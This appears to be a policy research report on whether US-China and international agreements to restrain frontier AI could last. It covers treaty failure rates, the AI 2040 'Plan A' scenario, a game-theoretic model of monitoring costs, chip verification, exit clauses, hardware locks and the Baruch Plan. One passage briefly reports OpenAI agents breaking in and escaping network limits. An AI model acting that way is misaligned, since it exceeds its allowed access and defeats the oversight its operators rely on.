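Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections. It is now two years old, but neither country is known to have wanted to let AI make that decision, and outsiders could not easily tell if either country had done so.

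Trump and Xi went a little further in September 2026, agreeing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On the same occasion, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed that it led by at least a year and said that a leading country should not open up its work to its rival.

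In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help both countries understand the danger, but it would not limit what either could build.

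After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The word "involved" also covers an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds. The agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement, but the public knows of it mainly from a television interview. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

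The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that neither government announced a major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips to stop Chinese firms from renting them in other countries, and China had threatened to retaliate. Much also depends on the two leaders personally. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks this leaves him less room to deliver what he promised.

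### What so short a record can show

Google's pledge, Biden's order and Anthropic's pledge lasted about 10.3 years combined, so their three endings give a rate of 29 per cent a year. None of the eleven treaties counted earlier ended before its fifteenth year. But this sample, like that of the four ended treaties, includes only restraints that ended. If the eleven other companies with safety frameworks had each kept a comparable pledge for two years, that would add 22 years and lower the rate to about 9 per cent.

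Whether AI restraints look unusually fragile depends on which surviving restraints are counted. If their true failure rate were 5 per cent a year, the top of the range estimated for treaties, the chance of three or more endings would be less than 2 per cent in 10.3 years and about 22 per cent in 32 years. Some of the eleven frameworks may never have contained a firm promise to pause, so it isn't clear that they belong in the count.

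A company's pledge is also weak evidence about a verified treaty because nobody else gives up anything in return. In the model used above for the INF Treaty, the value of the other side's restraint (pR) gives a member a reason to stay. For a company acting alone, pR is close to zero, and only the damage to its reputation (L) discourages it from breaking its pledge. A working treaty would raise pR. Anthropic argues that strict safeguards make sense only if competitors adopt them too, which is as much a reason to want a treaty as to doubt one.

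Google and Anthropic both gave competition as a reason, and Trump argued that Biden's order held back American companies. Cheating, which badly damaged the INF Treaty, played no part in ending any of these restraints. Competitive pressure came first, within a few years and before governments had asked developers to give up much.

Accidents have encouraged restraint. OpenAI's pauses followed its agents' break-in and a later escape from network limits, and the White House accord came soon afterwards. Chatham House thinks durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. The incidents of 2026 halted some training for weeks, but the American president remained unwilling to slow down while he believed his country was ahead.

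## What would wear down an international AI agreement

No government has promised to limit how powerful its country's AI can become, so nobody has seen how such a promise weakens. But two groups have planned an agreement in enough detail to show where it would come under strain, and both admit that it might fail.

### Two plans and their weak points

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop AI close to its present level. It would limit training runs (to 10²⁴ operations) and unmonitored chips, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes inspection harder. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that other powerful states could join. Members would pressure non-members with sanctions and export controls, and disrupt their projects if necessary. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence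 safely, "potentially decades".

Scher and colleagues think such an agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now. They concede that the political will does not exist, and that more capable AI or new ways of developing it could make the agreement less effective. Waiting also makes inspection harder, because chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

The second plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario in which Kokotajlo, Larsen and their co-authors set out the decade-long slowdown described earlier. They call it Plan A and describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its main steps, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), are these:

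1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each can audit.
2. In the early 2030s they let AI improve under a shared ceiling, which both raise at the same rate.
3. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts and put those systems to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.
4. In 2040 they restart development and go on to superintelligence.

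Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, gives three reasons why the deal could not last indefinitely. First, it would probably collapse politically within fifty years; New START and the Iran deal collapsed much sooner. Second, each country might have hidden about 1.5 per cent of its chips, which could produce a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so university-grade hardware might eventually be enough to train such a system.

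*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of Plan A, estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years, and about a 20 per cent chance that a secret project overtakes it. The first figure equals a failure rate of 6.9 per cent a year, above the 1 to 5 per cent suggested by past treaties, though it also counts deals that seriously degrade without breaking down. If the two dangers were independent, the deal would have a 40 per cent chance of getting through the decade without either. The author also gives Plan A a 95 per cent chance of leading to a great future if it follows the scenario, but that seems to assume that the deal holds.

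The scenario also sketches Plan S, a much longer shutdown. The co-author thinks the risk of breakdown makes it worse than Plan A. Another team member wrote in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S might be better.

### Algorithms that need less computing power

A limit on training runs gets weaker as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues, cited earlier, estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose the first dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods. At that pace, training it would fit within the 10²⁴ limit in under seven years. In about eleven years, it would take fewer than 10²² operations, and Scher and colleagues would require no approval for a training run that small. If the restrictions on research cut the pace to a third, those times would be about 20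 and 33 years.

Members could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but not for long. Halving a limit of 10²⁴ operations every eight months brings it to about 3 × 10¹⁹ after ten years. One H100 can perform that many in less than a day, assuming it runs at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, so the research restrictions matter at least as much as the limit on training.

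How long an agreement lasts depends heavily on whether researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms. One participant in the discussion of Plan A claimed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a ban on large training runs would also slow the search for ways around it. Another participant expected researchers to find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to stop them from publishing it. Neither offered much evidence, and past progress is a poor guide because nobody has tried to improve AI under such a ban.

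### More chips in more places

Chip supply is the main respect in which AI is easier to restrain than nuclear weapons. Governments found several ways to get enriched uranium, but advanced AI chips have no comparably easy substitute. Alexander notes that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design them and only a few factories can make them, including TSMC's in Taiwan, Intel's in the United States and SMIC's in China. Training a frontier model also takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

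Chips are scarce for now, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the shortage gives the United States more leverage. But they are already spreading. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes a deal that guaranteed G42, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi, imports of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, of which it would keep a fifth. Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for its national AI programme in September 2026 despite American warnings, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. If China became a large exporter, the United States could no longer control the supply alone, although the two countries could still control it together.

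Growth in the number of chips also makes inspectors' job harder. Suppose 100,000 hidden chips would be enough for a dangerous project. That is 1 per cent of the total if the world has 10 million AI chips, but only 0.05 per cent if it has 200 million, so inspectors would have to account for a larger share of the chips. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, because any stock hidden before the agreement would stop growing and become obsolete.

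Plan A would nevertheless build many more chips. It would have AI improve through added computing power because guards can protect a data centre more easily than an idea. The extra chips would speed up a race if the deal collapsed, and *Five counterintuitive insights* calls them "dry tinder". It proposes putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country could then easily reach the other's machines, and the owner would destroy them on leaving rather than let its rival seize them. This assumes that a government would destroy enormously valuable equipment in a crisis, when it would most want to keep it.

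### Hidden research, outside states and a growing prize

Scher and colleagues would police research through interviews and whistleblowers, because satellites can detect little of what a few people do when they work on an algorithm. Plan A would instead make nearly all research public, so that outside experts can judge how safe each system is. A secret project could read that research too. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that such a project could use 38 per cent of all progress under full openness, against 7 per cent if researchers worked in isolation. It also estimates that under isolation the wider world would receive almost none of the information it needed to judge safety, compared with 90 per cent under openness.

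Sharing research only between the American and Chinese governments would not solve the problem. As one participant in the Plan A discussion pointed out, if their researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, either government could use it in secret. The agreement would then depend on both governments being too afraid of the result to try, even if each thought the other might.

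States outside the agreement matter little as long as only the United States and China can build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues expect these two countries to bring in or restrain nearly all others, and Alexander doubts that any other country could do much with AI on its own. Both judgements become less reliable as training gets cheaper and chips spread, because the regime's failure rate rises with the number of countries able to break it.

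Governments may also have more to gain from breaking the agreement as time passes. Scher's agreement would stop AI well short of superintelligence, so a cheater would still be far from reaching it. Plan A would stop much closer to superintelligence so that expert-level systems could do the alignment research, but those systems could also help a cheater.

Economic growth that the agreement permits could also weaken it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would double roughly every year during Plan A's slowdown. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent. If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese after ten years, and China would have good reason to fear it. Plan A would confine such growth to special zones that all parties monitor,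 so inspectors would have much more to watch than data centres.

### How quickly a cheater could catch up

Plan A puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese developers at four to eight months. That fits the earlier estimates of six and seven months, though Trump claims a longer lead.

Part of the follower's speed may come from copying. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers are less likely to overtake American ones if they rely on covertly training their models on the outputs of American models. Such a follower would slow down as it approached a leader that had stopped, because it would have less left to copy.

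Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds this into a model of a pause. Suppose the follower's own research closes the gap by a fixed amount, a, each month, and copying closes a fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains. Starting from a gap of G, the follower reaches a halted leader after

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. Gan chooses the inputs so that a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, which is the guess of Plan A's authors. In the full model, copying then accounts for 81 per cent of its initial progress.

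In the full model, a also grows. Both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. The leader's response window is the time a follower needs to catch up once it starts cheating. This is 12 months if the cheating starts on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years, even though the leader's capability lead has not shrunk.

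### Why monitoring gets too expensive

A shorter window requires faster detection, and Gan works out when it would cost more than the agreement is worth. In the example, each country values a pause by both at 2.5, cheating successfully at 3.2, a race at 1.0, and waiting while the other cheats at 0.6. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A cheater that inspectors catch in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. One that they miss gets 3.2.
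2. Honesty, worth 2.5, is at least as good as this gamble if the chance of escaping is no more than (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68 per cent.
3. If monitoring detects cheating at a rate of m per month, the chance of escaping for a window of w months is exp(−mw). To deter cheating, m must be at least 0.383/w.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
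5. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Most that each country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Cooperation lasts longer if the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research. The matched research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, and extends the limit to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the matched research, extends it to 31.8 months. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a cheater to catch up before it ends.

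Other changes shorten cooperation or prevent an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months, and the result is the same if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. Even at the original cost, they don't agree if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

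### How far to trust the model

Gan does not present these dates as forecasts. The model shows that the window shrinks, but the month in which cooperation ends depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence supports the value the example assigns to winning control of AI. The size of the lag and the time needed to catch up are judgements from Plan A, and the growth of computing power is an assumption.

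The example may overstate how safe the agreement would be. It assumes that monitoring is sufficient if it makes cheating unprofitable, even though a cheater would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, members would want better odds. Giving inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time would cost 5.2 even on the first day, more than three times what either country would pay.

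The model may also be too pessimistic about hidden research. It assumes that the follower secretly runs its entire research programme, which would be very difficult if inspectors were counting its chips. A programme using 1 per cent of the chips would do its own research at a tenth of the speed, since speed varies with the square root of computing power. With research growth left out, the formula then gives a catching-up time of about 28 months instead of 12. The model also counts the leader being overtaken during the pause as a defeat, although in Gan's simulation the leader still reaches expert-level AI first after restarting.

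A pause agreement can be harder to enforce when a race is more dangerous. Gan's payoffs imply that a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and a pause 10 per cent, but in the scenario that the rest of the model draws on, the figures are about 80 and 2 per cent. With those risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join a race, even after catching a cheater, so its threat to respond is not credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, but after 10.4 months monitoring becomes too expensive.

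Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. This comparison does not show that Plan A would fail, because Gan's pause begins at an earlier stage of AI development and the example holds the payoffs and the cost of monitoring fixed. But Plan A's members would need to make inspection cheaper or cheating harder during the pause.

### Would China cheat, and could anyone tell?

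In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants limits on AI because it intends to break them. They say American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China is behind in several areas, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They compare the violations they expect to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct in the Cold War.

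They also call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile government. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would see no difference. (A footnote discloses that Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim, with the authors' editing.)

A recent case gives the sceptics some support. Fortune relays a report that the American government believes DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in violation of export controls, and has a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of them. American officials were unsure how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. But China never agreed to those controls, and no inspectors were counting chips there. The case is therefore stronger evidence that smuggling can defeat restrictions imposed from outside than that it would defeat an agreement that lets inspectors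 in.

Being behind could also give China a reason to comply. Alexander points out that an enforced tie is better for China than a race it expects to lose. In any case, Plan A assumes that both governments will cheat if they can.

Inspectors would not have to establish what every model was for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the narrower task of finding the chips and checking that nobody has used them for a large training run. Their main methods have different weaknesses:

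| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Governments must let them in |
| Location reporting | A chip's response times to distant servers show roughly where it is | Someone who extracts its secret key can fake its location |
| Re-running work | Inspectors repeat a sample of the computing that a site has declared | Both countries must trust the data centre where they do it |
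| Bandwidth limits | Groups of chips can send out text but not the large volumes of data that training requires | Inspectors need continuing physical access |
| Secure processors | A tamper-resistant device records what each chip is doing | Engineers must still design and test it |

Inspectors would have to account for almost all of a data centre's computing time. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would take one H100 chip about 700,000 hours. A site with 10,000 of these chips has nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, so a forbidden run could fit into the 1 per cent that inspectors failed to account for. Developers could also divide a run among several sites, which is why Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

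Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even one needed very soon, if they accepted enough physical access. But they assume strong political will, and they found that most of the methods needed years of further research. The secure processors might take less than two years and could be added to existing chips. Alexander expects Plan A's monitoring technology to take one or two years.

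An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also finds workable approaches. It identifies two problems that better chips would not remove. A country has difficulty proving that it is not doing something, and the openness needed to reassure a rival can expose the country's own secrets. Coe and Vaynman think the second problem has prevented most arms control. According to the Oxford report, the hardest case politically is detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case about military uses of AI than about very large training runs.

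## Treaty terms meant to make AI restraint last

Inspectors who can catch a government cheating still cannot stop it from leaving a treaty openly, as the United States left the ABM Treaty. Negotiators can try to influence the decision to leave through the treaty's terms, which set how a member may withdraw, when the restrictions end and what penalties follow a violation. But a term that prevents one kind of failure often encourages another.

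### Easy exit and wide membership

A government risks less by joining a treaty that it can leave. Helfer argues that exit clauses therefore attract more members and let them promise more. But members may then leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others put less into the treaty because they expect this. If the exit terms are too strict, governments may never reach an agreement, or may violate it when it becomes harder to comply with. An AI agreement needs many members and few departures, because a single capable country outside it could build the system that the members agreed not to build.

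A notice period is a compromise between free exit and no exit. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 international agreements and found longer notice periods where members had more reason to cheat, according to Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. Peacock and colleagues examined 619 environmental agreements and found that countries were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. A long notice period may attract members because it binds their partners too. But few of the 619 agreements had a long notice period, and environmental agreements rarely require a government to give up a weapon.

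A notice period can also outlast the government that gives notice. Members of the Paris Agreement on climate change could not leave in its first three years, and then had to give twelve months' notice. President Trump announced an American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States was out for 107 days (Huikuri 2023). Open Skies required only six months' notice, so Trump's exit from that treaty took effect two months before Biden became president. With twelve months' notice, Biden would have had about four months to cancel it. However, a long notice period does little to stop a country whose leaders still want to leave, and Trump began withdrawing from the Paris Agreement again in 2025.

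### No exit clause, or a fixed term

Leaving the exit clause out of a treaty has not stopped governments from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies had left the World Health Organization some years before, though neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. Helfer notes that all of them returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only stopped taking part. The missing clause may have made it easier to return, which helps if a regime can survive a lapse, but a few years' absence from an AI agreement could be much more dangerous.

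Members of the Washington Naval Treaty could not end it before the last day of 1936, and they had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to end the treaty on the earliest date allowed. These terms delayed the treaty's legal end but did not prevent violations. Some members had built ships over the limits before Japan gave notice.

A fixed term makes signing less risky but, as with New START, lets the treaty lapse if governments do nothing.

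### Ending restraint when it is safe

Most proposals for restraining AI expect development to resume eventually, so members need a way to decide when, unlike members of the ban on biological weapons, which is meant to be permanent. Finke surveyed eight regimes, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the ozone agreements, and found that none defines the point at which its purpose has been fulfilled and it can end. Their drafters mainly provided for members that wanted to leave before then.

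Finke's answer is a "relaxation condition", which members must meet before they raise the limit on training. Finke grades the options by how well each tracks the real danger, how easily members can check it, how much freedom it leaves them and whether it has worked before:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Leaves members free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
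| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke thinks safety progress is the only condition that tracks the danger well, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A council of experts could decide whether there has been enough progress, though governments might not accept its judgement. Scher and colleagues quote a 2025 public statement that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, along with strong public support. A technical test would be more precise but could be wrong. Finke describes one in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours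 trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Companies with money at stake would also keep trying to pass the test. If it wrongly clears an unsafe system 5 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one false pass. The agreement would then end under its own terms, and the danger would return. If the agreement relied on incident counts instead, someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents to prolong them.

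Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The limits would start at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out what safety requires. Members could then accept its conditions, extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

This gives researchers time to learn how restraint affects safety work, but it also sets a date on which disagreement could end the regime. Finke assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, 33 in all. If each independently had a 98 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be 51 per cent. Finke suggests that a smaller group could decide instead. If only the United States and China had to agree, the chance would rise to 96 per cent. Keeping the limits in force until members agreed to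 relax them would be safer still, though governments might be less willing to sign.

### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke's plan would let a member withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice immediately could resume large training runs by the time the outsider was ready. Without such an outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

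Four months' notice is short by past standards, as nearly three-quarters of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied had longer notice periods. It also protects members better against outsiders than against one another. If the treaty limits only training runs, a member could give notice, build a data centre lawfully and start training on the day it left. Twelve months would give the others more time to respond, but in Finke's scenario it could leave members waiting eight months after the outsider was ready. Drafters could require twelve months' notice but allow four if most members agreed that an outsider was nearly ready.

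*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a much harder line. The treaty would have no end date, and a member could leave only as follows:

1. It cites extraordinary events, as under the ABM Treaty, but gives twelve months' notice.
2. During those months it works with the treaty's agency to show that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves.
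3. Under the agency's supervision, it hands over or permanently disables its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips.
4. After leaving, it remains open to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These include sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack.

Requiring governments to destroy their data centres before leaving would make them much less likely to leave as a bargaining tactic. The United States used this tactic with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which it left in 1984 and rejoined in 2003 after the agency had dealt with its complaints.

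Under the draft's exit terms, a government could leave lawfully only by giving up the means to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to build it would do better to cheat, or to announce that it was leaving and keep its chips. Keeping the chips after announcing its exit would at least be an obvious violation, so the other members would know early.

A small country that imports its chips might obey, since the United States and China could cut off its supply, but neither of those two could easily force the other to obey. If one of them kept its chips, the other members would have to accept this or threaten a nuclear power. Under the draft, members promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, but a state that had left would no longer be bound by this.

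A great power would probably not accept these terms. The US Senate rejected even the nuclear test ban, which let members keep their weapons. The draft would also create a 15-seat council in which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have no veto. A majority of eight could tighten the limits as algorithms improve, which would help prevent erosion, but it could also override both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would start with only those two governments on the council, which seems more realistic. The website presents its draft as an illustration and says its writers are not policymakers.

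### Automatic penalties

Governments rarely write penalties into arms control treaties. Koremenos (2014) notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment provisions, although its members face strong temptations to cheat. She argues that governments sometimes leave punishment out on purpose because everyone understands that cheating may be punished anyway. The draft AI treaty lists penalties, including the loss of hardware and calls for sanctions, but lets the council decide whether to use them.

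An automatic penalty would remove that delay and could reduce the need for intrusive inspection. In the earlier example, a government gained 4 by cheating undetected and lost 1 if caught, so deterring it required an 80 per cent chance of detection. If a penalty that was certain to follow detection raised the loss to 4, a 50 per cent chance would be enough. Inspections in that example revealed dangerous secrets only when the chance of detection exceeded 60 per cent, so the penalty would allow an agreement that would otherwise be impossible.

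The danger is false alarms. Suppose a member has a 2 per cent chance of violating the agreement each year, inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations, and they wrongly accuse an honest member in 5 per cent of years. About 73 per cent of penalties would then fall on honest members, which would have good reason to leave. Reviewing accusations before imposing penalties would prevent some of these mistakes, but would also give actual violators more time.

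The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a nearly automatic penalty. A participant that complained of serious non-compliance could bring back the old UN sanctions, and no veto could prevent it. Britain, France and Germany restored the sanctions this way in 2025, but Iran still did not account for its enriched uranium.

### Jointly held keys

Governments might not need to punish a breakout if they could build the limits into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and enforces agreed rules. The design would be public so rival governments could examine it. Each party would hold a secret key for approving certain actions with a digital signature the others could not forge.

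The effect depends on what the keys control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that begin a frontier training run only after all parties have approved it. Under *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), chips might need regular new signatures to keep working, though these would come from the company or authority that supplies the computing power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would require signatures from all members, or a large share of them, to change the rules on the chips.

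| What needs approval | If another party refuses | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The run does not start | One party can block safe and useful projects |
| Continuing to use the chips | The chips stop working | One party can shut down services that another depends on |
| Changing the rules | The old rules stay | One party can stop the others from tightening the limits |

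A government that left an agreement could start a forbidden training run the same day on ordinary chips, but if its chips had secure locks, it would first have to make new ones without them. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, this would be gradual enough for others to react. If a country's factories could replace 2 per cent of its chips a month and a dangerous project needed 20 per cent, the locks would add ten months to the response window. In Gan's example, the window is down to 5.7 months after two years, and monitoring then costs 1.80, more than the 1.5 that each country would pay. Extending the window to 15.7 months would cut the cost to about 0.66, provided the follower could do no useful research while replacing its chips.

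These ten months depend on the locks holding. A government could spend years secretly learning to break them on its own chips, and others could not start responding until someone noticed. Scher (2025) said in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that current chips have major security problems when the adversary is a state that owns them. Scher and Thiergart think chips that reveal tampering are highly feasible within one to five years, but these would not prevent it, so members would still need to respond. Locks would also not stop the use of hidden older chips or research done on paper.

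It is unclear whether governments would accept jointly held keys. A country falling behind in AI might welcome a guaranteed say over how others used it. The leading country would give up more, and few American presidents would want China to be able to switch off American data centres. Governments would more readily accept keys needed only for changing the rules, because no rival could use them to interrupt ordinary work.

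### Fewer failures or different ones

Whether a treaty term lowers the failure rate depends on what a government would do if the term blocked its first choice. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance each year of ending through lawful exit and a 1 per cent chance of ending through cheating. If negotiators remove the exit clause and the governments that would have left obey instead, the yearly failure rate falls from 3 to 1 per cent, and the chance of lasting fifty years rises from 22 to 61 per cent. If those governments cheat instead, the rate stays at 3 per cent and the other members lose the advance notice that a lawful exit would have given them.

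Long notice periods and agreements that continue by default probably lower the failure rate, because they prevent impulsive exits and keep agreements from lapsing when nobody chose to end them. They do little against a government determined to build superintelligence. For a great power, a ban on leaving or a duty to surrender chips would mostly turn lawful exits into violations. Automatic penalties could reduce cheating if inspectors rarely made mistakes, but otherwise they would drive out honest members. A safety test replaces the risk of an early exit with the risk of a wrong result, so it helps only if the test is less likely to be wrong than governments are to lose patience. Secure hardware locks would help most, because they would slow even a determined government's breakout, but nobody has yet shown that they can withstand such a government.

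## World monopoly and AI enforcement as ways to make a regime permanent

No treaty term can reliably hold a great power that is determined to leave, so some writers have looked for something stronger than a treaty. A regime's failure rate could fall towards zero only if rivals lost the ability to break out and the regime no longer depended on each new government's willingness to maintain it.

A regime that depends on governments has a minimum failure rate. Suppose two great powers each change leaders every five years on average, and each new leader has a 5 per cent chance of abandoning the regime. That alone gives a failure rate of 2 per cent a year, however good the inspections are. If the yearly rate never falls below a fixed minimum, the regime is certain to fail eventually, because the sum of its yearly hazards grows without limit.

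Some people propose a world monopoly on the dangerous technology to eliminate rivals, and others propose AI enforcement so that the regime no longer depends on governments. Either would create a self-entrenching regime, meaning one that becomes steadily harder to overthrow or abandon as it operates.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to a world monopoly on a dangerous technology in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, a group of American experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, completed a plan called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the group thought inspections alone could not control atomic energy. The group proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several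 countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation, rather than immediate punishment, to enforce the rules.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out these main features:

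1. The authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest.
2. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise a secret weapons programme.
3. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.
4. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the system was working.

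Baruch also made an argument for a monopoly that is still one of the best. If only the authority may lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it is breaking the rules, and inspectors don't have to establish the work's purpose. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, any member may enrich uranium, so inspectors have to work out what an enrichment plant is for.

He wanted to abolish the veto because there would be little time to respond. He said a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an authority plant on its own soil might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan therefore allowed less time to respond but gave a much clearer warning.

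### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would set its own penalties. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

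Baruch's plan would have started with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have collected the information and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He compared the Soviet Union to a card player who held only two cards, its uranium deposits and its scientific progress, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to play. Gromyko's plan was just as lopsided, since the United States would have disarmed before it knew what the Soviet Union had.

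A fairer order would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe list so many obstacles that they consider its failure overdetermined:

- Stalin was committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project.
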